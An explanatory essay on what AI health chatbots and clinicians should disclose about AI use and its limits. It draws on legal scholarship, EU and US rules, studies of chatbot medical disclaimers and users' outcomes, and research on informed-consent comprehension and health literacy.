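To apply the reasonable-person test, the manager asks of each fault on the list whether a sensible customer who knew about it would act differently. Wrong doses for children clearly qualify and clumsy French doesn't, but many faults are harder to judge. Cohen suggests measuring what people find material by giving them short stories about a medical recommendation, mentioning the AI in only some of them, and comparing how many accept the advice. The manager could test a single fault this way by showing 200 parents an answer about cough syrup and telling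 half of them that the chatbot gets one children's dose in twenty wrong. If 15 of the 100 uninformed parents would phone the pharmacist and 60 of the 100 informed ones would, the fault is material. If the numbers are 15 and 17, either parents don't care about the fault or they didn't take in the warning.

Such an experiment can't settle the legal question, because the idea of a "reasonable" person is partly moral. Cohen imagines a man who refuses AI advice about his cancer because his brother died in an assembly-line accident involving AI. The use of AI obviously matters to him, but a court might decide it wouldn't matter to a reasonable patient.

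The individual test is hard to meet with a leaflet and much easier to meet with software. A chatbot can show the warning about children's doses when asked about a four-year-old's cough and omit it for a man with hay fever. But it has only what the user types. A mother who asks how much paracetamol is safe may not mention that it is for her son, so the manager would do well to show everyone the few facts that could be dangerous to miss.

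She could also let customers choose how much to read. Cohen is sceptical of this, because people can't tell whether they want information until they know what it is. He compares it to telling someone that a lot of people were talking about them yesterday and asking whether they would like to hear what was said. His objection applies to O'Neill's recommendation of a short notice with an easy way to get more, but it doesn't defeat the recommendation, because a link that reads "How often this assistant gets doses wrong" instead of "Learn more" tells customers roughly what they would be skipping.

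### When doctors may keep quiet about AI

Lawyers and ethicists have mostly discussed a different situation, in which a doctor uses AI without the patient knowing. In Cohen's main example, a doctor recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains the risks carefully, but doesn't mention that her recommendation came from software that had analysed the patient's age, tumour size and other details.

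Cohen concludes that American courts would generally not hold a doctor liable for failing to tell a patient that she used AI software. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and experience with their last thirty patients, and nobody expects them to list all of these. If the software is one more input of that kind, doctors don't need to single it out.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the doctor. A New Jersey man asked for a particular urologist, Dr Pirozzi, to remove his kidney stones. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated instead, and the state's supreme court allowed the patient to sue. The more automatically a doctor adopts software's advice, the more the software looks like a substitute doctor. Courts have also required doctors to disclose their own interests, as when a California physician removed a patient's spleen without saying that he meant to develop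 a cell line from it. The closest parallel is a hospital that buys AI to save money rather than to improve care.

Cohen therefore thinks a claim is more plausible if the software dominates the decision, serves some goal other than the patient's health, or works in a way nobody can explain. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks is also in a weaker position. Cohen isn't sure he would find these arguments fully persuasive if he were the judge.

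Cohen's discussion of unexplainable software shows that the grounds for trusting a system, such as a clinical trial or a regulator's review, matter more than whether doctors can explain how it works. Doctors recommend aspirin without being able to say how it works, and no one objects, because they have good evidence that it does. A patient would want to know if her doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, because there are no grounds for trusting it. If the law is to change, Cohen would have doctors disclose AI when they lack such grounds, or when hospital policy or an insurer makes it hard for them to overrule the software.

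In 1989 the physician Howard Brody proposed a more demanding standard, under which doctors should reveal the basis of their recommendation by thinking out loud in language the patient can follow. A doctor would then have to mention the software. Cohen objects that doctors rarely meet this standard in ordinary cases either, so applying it would mean condemning much more than silence about AI. He also worries that patients who hear about everything can't pick out the serious risks, and that some might reject good advice merely because a computer contributed to it.

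Cohen was writing before ChatGPT existed, but his criteria give a chatbot company a stronger reason to disclose limits than they give the doctor in his example to mention her software. People who use a public chatbot already know that it is AI. But with no doctor involved, it may be their only source, and usually no regulator has checked how well it answers their kind of question. Cohen thinks doctors should speak up under similar conditions.

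Some limits are material only to certain people. Cohen considers software that recommends breast cancer treatment but was trained on data from too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ. Withdrawing the software could leave these women worse off if it still works better for them than the alternative. Doctors might instead tell them that the recommendation could be less accurate for them and ask whether they want to use it.

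When Cohen wrote, he knew of no published data on whether patients find AI material. Five years later, *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) cited several surveys, in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. This is good evidence that patients care, but weaker evidence that they would decide differently. The law doesn't seem to have changed much. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says there is little case law and that consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

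Despite the surveys, Mello and colleagues don't want doctors to disclose every AI tool. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they think this would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. They would base disclosure on how great the risk of physical harm is, given how likely errors are to reach the patient, and on whether the patient could use the information, for example to opt out. Depending on the answers, the hospital would ask for permission, only tell the patient, or do neither. Even when it does neither, they want the hospital as an organisation to be open about its use of AI and to involve patients in overseeing it.

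An invented case in Mello's slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, shows why the second question matters. A hospital uses software called VitalSign to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk reaches 25%. Mr Park has just had surgery, and his other conditions make some of his normal readings unusual. He develops sepsis, no alert comes, and he dies. Mr Park could have done very little with a notice that the software is weaker for patients like him. His nurse needed that notice, because she could have watched him more closely.

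Where disclosure is appropriate, Mello lists six things to tell patients: that the hospital uses an AI tool, what it does, roughly how it works and what part the clinician plays, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors the tool's performance, including in subgroups, and what choice patients have about it. The list has no separate item for what the tool tends to get wrong. That may be tolerable when a clinician checks the output, but it would be a serious gap in a notice for people using a chatbot alone.

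Mello's advice to hospitals buying AI is closer to what a chatbot notice needs. She suggests asking the developer what the tool did less well in testing, and what problems the developer would train users to look out for. The answer to the second question would be close to a draft of a targeted disclosure.

The framework in the JAMA article covers only tools with human oversight, because health care rarely used any other kind. That has begun to change. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians check its actions only at first. The two questions still apply when no clinician is involved, and the answers tend to favour disclosure, because a chatbot user can nearly always do something, even if that is only phoning a pharmacist. The fault with children's doses scores high on both harm and opportunity to act, while the clumsy French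 scores low on harm.

### What the law requires, and for whom

Legislators have already made some of these choices. The table sets out the main rules as they affect health care.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact with an AI system | That it is AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Its accuracy, known risks and limits | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products |
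| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People whom certain high-risk decisions harm | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Little practical effect likely before 2 December 2027 |
| California AB 3030 | Patients who receive AI-written clinical messages that no licensed provider has reviewed | That AI wrote the message, and how to reach a person | 1 January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Patients whose practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | That the practitioner uses it | 1 September 2025 |
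| US federal rule HTI-1 | Clinicians using predictive tools in certified record software | How the developer built and tested the tool, and its known limits | 1 January 2025 |

The later EU dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new timetable. Most of Article 50 took effect as planned, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty to mark AI-generated text, images and sound. The American federal rule may not last, because the health department proposed in December 2025 to drop the rule's requirements on AI tools.

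Only Article 13 and the federal rule directly address how a system fails, and both direct that information to professionals. Members of the public mostly learn only that AI is involved. This division makes sense for somebody like Mr Park, but it doesn't help a person using a chatbot at home without a nurse. A clinic could comply with the California law without ever telling patients that its messages might be wrong. The pharmacy's chatbot probably falls outside that law, which names hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices but not pharmacies.

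Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, writes that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but Article 86, which creates this right, applies only to systems in one annex of the Act. That annex includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software falls outside it and counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Patients whose scans are read by a computer will therefore often have no claim under Article 86.

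Ankolekar is more convincing on the EU's older data protection law, which gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. In medicine, a doctor usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

### What users are actually told

None of these rules requires the makers of general chatbots to tell the public how often their chatbots get medical questions wrong, so companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI's warning has long read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google have used similar wording. These warnings are the same for every question, so any warning specific to health has to appear in the chatbot's answer.

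Such warnings became much rarer between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 models 500 common patient questions, repeating each question three times. They counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or that its answer doesn't replace professional advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

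The decline in these averages was not uniform across models. Only one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022, and the later years combine companies whose models include disclaimers at very different rates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the 2022 figure. But among OpenAI's models alone, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the programming interface (API), so their figures don't count the fixed disclaimer line that users see in the ordinary apps.

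The early disclaimers also weren't always where users needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, which are the topics a pharmacy's customers would ask about.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers included advice to consult a professional. The queries all came from people with undiagnosed symptoms, who may well need such advice more often than people asking about a lab result. Still, the two studies together suggest that by 2025 chatbots rarely told people "I am not a doctor," though they very often advised seeing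 one.

That may be a good trade for safety, because "see a doctor" gives people something to do, and the advice in Reis and colleagues' study became more urgent as the symptoms became more serious. But the raters judged that a third of the queries needed no more than self-care or a delayed check, and three of the four models mostly recommended a doctor for these too. Advice given with nearly every answer has some of the weakness of a general warning.

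Later studies report such different rates of disclaimers that it is hard to quote a single figure. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* covers newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers that involved images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about X-rays of children's hips. Sharma and colleagues had found them in 11.7% of answers about mammograms when they tested the May 2024 version of the same model, and in none when they tested the November version. The studies used different images and questions, and such small changes seem to affect the rate a great deal. To know what its users are told, a company has to test its own product with their questions.

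How often a system gives disclaimers matters less than whether they accompany its dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship to the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases can't establish much, but on this evidence a user who checked only the answers with disclaimers might have found harmful ones no more often than a user who checked answers at random.

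Sharma and colleagues recommend that every medical answer include a disclaimer, and that the disclaimer adapt to the seriousness of the case. The second recommendation seems much better than the first. If every answer about hay fever carries a warning, people will have seen it dozens of times before they ask about something dangerous.

### What a reasonable user would want to know

Ankolekar offers a more useful starting point than the standard disclaimer. Software marks a spot on a lung scan and gives an 87% probability of cancer, and the patient asks why the computer thinks so. The radiologist has a score and a coloured map of the areas the software weighted most, neither of which answers the question. Ankolekar doubts that more technical detail would help and proposes that an explanation for patients should contain four things:

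- what the system recommends, and for which decision
- how confident it is, and what that means in practice
- its relevant limitations, such as poorer performance for some groups
- what other options the patient has

The explanation works if patients can answer these questions afterwards, which is a stricter standard than any law in the table sets. However, Ankolekar hasn't tested the list on patients, and using it depends on somebody knowing the relevant limitations.

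A large experiment shows how easily a company could misjudge which limits to disclose. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might come up at home, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain each one. Each participant was given one of three chatbots to consult or, in the control group, used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

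When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did worse than the control group, though the paper's summary describes them as doing no better. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the controls did. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Overall, 43% of those responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

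Knowledge was lost at two points. For every 100 cases, the models could name a relevant condition in 95 when they had the full facts, mentioned one in about 69 on average when talking to a person, and the person wrote one down in 34 at most. The first loss occurred partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of these 16 users added more later. The second loss was larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Users apparently couldn't tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, since their final lists were only slightly more accurate than the suggestions.

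A company that looked only at its own tests could truthfully announce that its chatbot names a relevant condition 95% of the time. This would be about the most misleading true statement it could make, because users care how well they will do with the chatbot. Based on the experiment, a reasonable user with worrying symptoms would want to read something like this:

> In a test, people who asked a chatbot about symptoms named a likely cause about one time in three. People who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better. Both groups chose the right level of care less than half the time, and often chose too little. It helps to describe all your symptoms, including when they began. Sudden or severe symptoms need medical help, regardless of the chatbot's answer.

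The warning "can make mistakes" is vaguer than this, and it also makes users suspicious of the chatbot's answers, when the larger loss came after the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition. A user who becomes generally suspicious may reject the correct suggestion along with the wrong ones. The warning also leaves out how people do without a chatbot and that what users type affects the answer. The usual advice to check important information is fairly well supported, since the people who looked elsewhere did better.

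The three legal tests lead to different conclusions about the longer statement. Custom doesn't require it, but a reasonable person would probably find most of it significant. Under the individual test, the company should show it to people who ask about symptoms but not to people who want help with a cover letter. The statement also covers only half of Ankolekar's list, the limitations and the alternatives. A fixed notice can't include the other half, the recommendation and its confidence, because they differ from one answer to the next.

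These figures are too old for a company to copy into a notice today. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, which would reduce the first loss. It is harder to guess whether they have reduced the second, since the models could already produce most of the answers in 2024. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users.

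A company can find out which limits to disclose only by repeating the experiment with its current model and real people. Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper substitutes, and neither worked. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. When other AI models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans, and their results didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. Paying the human participants £2.25 each cost about £3,000 in total. Even with the cost of the doctors' time added, a large company could afford the experiment.

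## Estimating how much the audience will understand

In *Informed Consent*, Cassileth, Zupkis and colleagues (1980) questioned 200 cancer patients within a day after they signed consent forms for chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. Only 60% understood what their treatment was and why it was given, and only 55% could correctly name at least one major risk. 40% said they had read the form carefully, and most thought consent forms were meant to protect the doctor.

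These people had cancer, and someone had just explained a serious treatment to them, whereas the pharmacy manager's customers will have a cough and see a few sentences on a screen. The invented example of 100 users at the start assumed that half of those who noticed a warning would understand it, which doesn't seem especially pessimistic given these results.

### What patients grasp and what they miss

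Researchers have repeated this kind of test many times, mostly on people in clinical trials. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies. They excluded studies that compared or tried out ways of informing people, so their figures reflect ordinary practice. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies, all with an available questionnaire, and reported the spread of results without averaging them.

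| What participants had to understand | Share who did, pooled (Tam and colleagues) | Lowest and highest result (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 63–100% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 54–96% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | – |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% | 35–97% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | – |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7–100% |
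| Their data stay confidential | 66.2% | – |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% | – |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% | – |
| The benefit to them is uncertain | 62.4% | – |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | – |
| Some participants may get a placebo, a dummy treatment | 53.3% | 13–87% |
| Randomisation: chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% | 10–96% |

People best understand points that resemble everyday life, such as being free to refuse or leave. They have the most trouble with randomisation and placebos, which most of them will never have encountered outside a trial. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, one patient knew that a computer would make a random selection, but thought this meant entering his condition so that the computer could work out which treatment suited him. A staff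 member recalled patients who agreed to join and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" These patients had heard the right words but took them to describe something more familiar, a doctor choosing what is best. AI users could easily do the same. A person who reads that a chatbot "can make mistakes" may picture the slips of a knowledgeable pharmacist and not realise that the chatbot sometimes invents a dose.

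The evidence on risks is messier. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's table only partly supports their conclusion that few participants understood the risks. In three of their studies, 7%, 20% and 30% of participants understood the risks or side effects, but in three others at least 79% did. The highest figure, 100%, comes partly from a study in which people could look up the answers in the consent form. The review's text also gives 97% as the best result for placebos, although its table shows nothing above 87%, and the review presents two of Tam and colleagues' pooled figures as its own. Tam and colleagues' estimate that about two thirds of participants understand the risks seems the better guide, though the results of the studies they pooled also varied widely.

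Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers test people. Participants who answered in their own words did worse than those who picked from a list at identifying the study's purpose, recognizing their freedom to refuse or withdraw, and naming a risk. Tam and colleagues suspect that lists inflate scores because people can choose a plausible answer without thinking much about it. The longer researchers waited before testing, the fewer participants could name a risk. Scoring also matters. Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, tested 18 heart attack patients and gave half marks for "don't know", reasoning that these patients were at least aware that they didn't know. Under that rule, a patient who answered "don't know" to every question would score 50% and count as having partial understanding.

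A disclosure usually makes several points, and fewer people will understand all of them than understand any one. In the pooled figures, 75.8% of participants understood withdrawal, 69.6% purpose, 67.0% risks and 52.1% randomisation. If understanding one point were unrelated to understanding another, about 18% would understand all four (the product of the four figures). If everybody who understood randomisation also understood the rest, 52% would. The actual share is probably between the two, because people who follow one part of an explanation tend to follow others. This is a good reason for the pharmacy manager to limit her notice to the one or two facts that somebody could be hurt by not knowing.

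Participants' understanding didn't measurably improve over thirty years, even though research guidelines became stricter. Tam and colleagues offer four possible explanations: participants may already understand as much as they can, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or there may be too little data to show a gain. The first is the least convincing, because better forms and longer conversations have raised scores in experiments.

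Most of this evidence concerns consent to research. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand less, because trial staff explain things more thoroughly. The few figures for surgery are at least no better than those for research. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* reports that patients who had the usual consent process scored 57% and 58% on their understanding of two knee operations in a British study, and 50% for gallbladder and hernia surgery in an American one. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* found that 94% of women at an Ethiopian hospital knew why they were having their operation, but 70.5% didn't know the risks of the anaesthetic. Only nine of the 298 women had read the consent form.

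### Misunderstanding or hope

Patients may also give a wrong answer because the right one is unbearable. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) reports on 1,193 Americans with lung or bowel cancer that had spread. All had chosen chemotherapy, which could relieve symptoms and add weeks or months of life but could not cure them. Interviewers asked how likely they had thought it was, after talking with their doctors, that chemotherapy would cure them. Among lung cancer patients, 69% gave an answer other than "not at all likely", as did 81% of those with bowel cancer.

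That strict standard counts "a little likely", "don't know" and a refusal to answer as wrong. The figure is much lower in *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer*, where 17% of patients believed that their incurable cancer would probably be "cured completely", but the question and the patients were different. Still, even a slight belief in a cure can matter, because a patient who wrongly thinks she has a 1% chance of one may choose a treatment she would otherwise refuse. Weeks and colleagues cite research in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a substantially longer life without one.

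Weeks and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations, so they couldn't tell whether patients had never heard the truth, had misunderstood it, or knew it and gave a more hopeful answer to a stranger on the telephone.

Gramling, Fiscella and colleagues (2016) separated some of these possibilities in *Determinants of Patient-Oncologist Prognostic Discordance in Advanced Cancer*. They asked 236 patients and their oncologists to estimate the patient's chances of living two more years, and also asked the patients what they believed their oncologist would say. The two estimates differed clearly in 161 cases, and the patient was nearly always the more optimistic. If these patients had been hoping against their doctors' advice, they should have known that their doctors disagreed, but only 17 did. Another 42 said they didn't know what their doctor thought, and the other 102 guessed wrong. In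 about half of the 161 cases, the oncologist remembered discussing the prognosis completely.

There is also evidence that hope raises patients' estimates. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012), in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, randomly assigned 171 patients to different versions of a question about benefit. Patients asked how many in 100 would benefit gave an average of 43, while those asked how confident they were that they themselves would benefit gave an average of 64. The groups had gone through the same kind of consent process, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in what they knew. However, 43 in 100 is probably still too high for trials this early, which suggests that some misunderstanding remains even after accounting for hope.

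Patients in the studies behind *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* made a similar distinction when they compared joining a trial to buying a lottery ticket, which people do hoping to win but not expecting to. In *Coping and Perception of Prognosis in Patients With Indolent Non-Hodgkin’s Lymphoma*, 66.7% of patients reported that their oncologist had called the disease incurable, but only 35.4% said they were unlikely to be cured. So at least three in ten had understood what their oncologist said without coming to believe it themselves.

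Both things clearly happen. Gramling and colleagues' results make me-too optimism an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement over survival, while the lymphoma patients show that people can repeat a message accurately without believing it applies to them. Anyone testing an AI disclosure can also ask two questions. The manager could ask parents what the notice says about children's doses, and then how likely it is that the answer on their screen is wrong. Parents who get the first question wrong haven't understood the notice. Those who get it right but are certain that the answer on their screen is correct have understood the notice but don't think it applies to them, and clearer wording probably won't help them much.

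### Predicting who will understand

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Researchers measure it partly to predict who will struggle to understand an explanation. The three best-known tests measure different skills, all narrower than that definition.

The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM) is a list of 66 health words of increasing difficulty, which people read aloud. They get a point for each word they pronounce correctly, and a score of 44 or lower counts as low. The test is quick, but a person can pronounce "osteoporosis" without knowing what it is. The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) is closer to real reading. People fill 50 gaps in health texts, choosing each missing word from four options, and answer 17 questions about things like prescription labels and appointment slips. It doesn't measure whether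 they can find such information themselves or tell good advice from bad.

People taking the Newest Vital Sign read the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream and answer six questions, some of which need arithmetic. The test therefore also measures numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, but a poor score doesn't show whether someone had trouble with the reading or the arithmetic. Researchers also interpret scores differently. *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults* classifies two or three correct answers as "possibly limited" literacy, whereas other researchers call any score below four limited. According to *Chinese health literacy scale for tuberculosis patients*, a review of 51 studies of health literacy measurement found none that measured the full set of skills.

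Literacy scores do predict understanding. Aristizabal, Nataraj and colleagues (2023), in *Social Determinants of Health and Informed Consent Comprehension*, tested 223 parents who had just enrolled a child with cancer in a trial at a San Diego hospital. On a 100-point test of what they had consented to, parents with limited literacy on the Newest Vital Sign averaged 68 and the others averaged 79. The gap was widest on alternatives to the trial, where the averages were 54 and 83. Parents who used Spanish with the medical staff also scored lower, but Hispanic ethnicity made no difference to the overall score once the researchers adjusted for literacy, language and a few other factors. Parents with adequate literacy averaged only 73 on risks and benefits, so good readers can also fail to understand a disclosure.

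Researchers can measure a whole population's health literacy by testing people on tasks or by asking them how hard they find things. In 2003, the US Department of Education's National Assessment of Adult Literacy tested more than 19,000 adults on tasks such as reading a medicine label or a vaccination chart. It put 36% at the two lowest of four levels of health literacy and only 12% at the highest. The department never repeated the health scale, so the best American figures are more than twenty years old.

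The newest performance data come from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which isn't about health. In the 2023 round, 26% of adults across the participating OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, meaning they can manage short, simple texts at most. In the United States, 28% scored at that level in literacy, up from 19% in 2017, and 34% did in numeracy. Adults with such low numeracy may struggle to understand a notice that says the chatbot gets "one dose in twenty" wrong.

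European researchers have mostly asked people to rate how easy or difficult they find tasks such as understanding what a doctor says or judging whether health information in the media is reliable. The first large survey, in eight countries in 2011, classed 47% of people as having limited health literacy. The HLS19 Consortium (2021), in *International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations of the European Health Literacy Population Survey 2019–2021*, reported 46% for 17 countries. These figures don't show that Europeans read worse than Americans, even though the American figure is 36%. People who rate a task as difficult may be describing a confusing health system, and people who misunderstand their doctor without noticing may rate understanding the doctor as easy.

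People with low health literacy scores tend to have worse health. Berkman, Sheridan and colleagues (2011) reviewed 96 studies in *Low Health Literacy and Health Outcomes* and found that people with low health literacy were hospitalized and used emergency care more often. They had fewer mammograms and flu vaccinations, and were worse at showing how to take their medicines and at interpreting labels. Older people with low health literacy also had higher death rates. The evidence on numeracy was too limited or inconsistent for a firm conclusion.

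The studies can't show that clearer information would remove these differences, because people who read poorly also tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling, and some have failing memories. A woman who misses her mammogram may have misread the letter, or she may be unable to take the morning off work. Illness can also lower a person's score on a reading test. Statistical adjustment deals with some of this, but only for factors that researchers measured. The study of older adults' physical decline followed people over time, which establishes that the low score came before the decline, but a third factor could still have caused both. Only experiments that change the information and nothing else can show how much of the gap clearer information would close.

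### Feeling informed

The cheapest way to find out whether people understood is to ask them, and many organisations do just that. It doesn't work well.

Schwaegermann, Schranz and colleagues (2021), in *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, surveyed 89 newly diagnosed patients at a German cancer centre in late 2015. Of these patients, 85% agreed that the doctor had taken enough time, and about seven in ten found the consent form easy to understand. But a substantial proportion couldn't properly answer questions about their own diagnosis or the aim of their treatment. Some wrote only "cancer", and others left the space blank. Schwaegermann and colleagues take this as proof of poor understanding, which is a little harsh, because someone who writes "cancer" may just be keeping the answer short. Their evidence about the treatment aim is stronger. A quarter of patients were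 at least partly unclear about it, and most of these were receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve or delay an illness that doctors cannot cure.

Satisfaction stayed high six months later, but only 52 of the 89 patients answered the second questionnaire. Those who dropped out had less schooling and were less likely to be receiving curative treatment, so the second result left out the patients with the most reason to complain.

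In a study of Argentine rheumatology patients, which Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include in their review, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but 14.3% showed a high level of knowledge when tested.

The more encouraging Romanian results in *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) are useful as an upper limit, because they probably show roughly how well a calm, educated reader can do with a short text and easy questions. The 275 adult volunteers, recruited online, read a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and answered eight multiple-choice questions. They weren't ill and faced no decision. Their average age was 32, and about seven in ten had a degree. They scored an average of 6.8 out of 8 and rated their own understanding at 4.2 out of 5. Even in this group, only 65% of the answers to one question were correct.

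The correlation between felt and tested understanding was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.12, so felt understanding accounted for roughly an eighth of the variation in how people ranked on the test. If a company surveys its users and nearly all of them say its notice is clear, it has therefore learned very little about whether any particular group of them could say what the notice means.

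Good ratings can even go with worse understanding. In Weeks and colleagues' study, 74% of lung cancer patients who gave their doctor a perfect score for communication still hoped for a cure, compared with 61% of those who gave the lowest scores. For bowel cancer, the figures were 85% and 72%. Patients seem to rate doctors as better communicators when the doctors sound more optimistic. The same may well happen with software, so a company that chooses between two notices by asking which one users like better could end up with the one that worries them less.

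### What people know about the limits of AI

There seems to be no equivalent of Tam and colleagues' table for AI. Researchers have rarely shown people an ordinary chatbot warning and then tested what they took it to mean, so there are too few studies to pool. Nobody can say what share of users know that a chatbot may invent a source, that it can be wrong while sounding sure, or that asking it to check its own answer is weak protection. The available evidence is about related questions.

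In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, the Pew Research Center (2023) tested whether 11,004 American adults could recognise AI in six common uses, such as product recommendations and spam filters. Three in ten got all six right. Pew ran the quiz in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and people have had a great deal of practice since. In any case, knowing that a spam filter uses AI doesn't help anyone judge when to distrust a chatbot.

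In a more relevant experiment, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants language models' answers to test questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. The models in that experiment are now old, so the size of the error has probably changed, but people may still treat length as a sign of reliability.

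Researchers have also begun to measure AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI and judge it sensibly. In *A Systematic Review of AI Literacy Scales*, Lintner (2024) found 16 questionnaires, most of which ask people to rate themselves. That is discouraging, given the medical results on felt and tested understanding. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four problems, and those who rated their own AI literacy higher were worse at judging how they had done. If the pharmacy manager asks customers whether they know how chatbots work and shows her notice only to those who say no, she may leave out some of the people who most need it.

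Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured what people actually know about AI. Across several studies and a comparison of countries, people who knew less were more willing to use it. This surprised the people who had been asked to predict the result. Those who knew less were more willing because they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to need a human mind, not because they thought it more capable or more ethical. The link between knowing less and being willing to use AI was weaker for tasks that didn't seem distinctively human.

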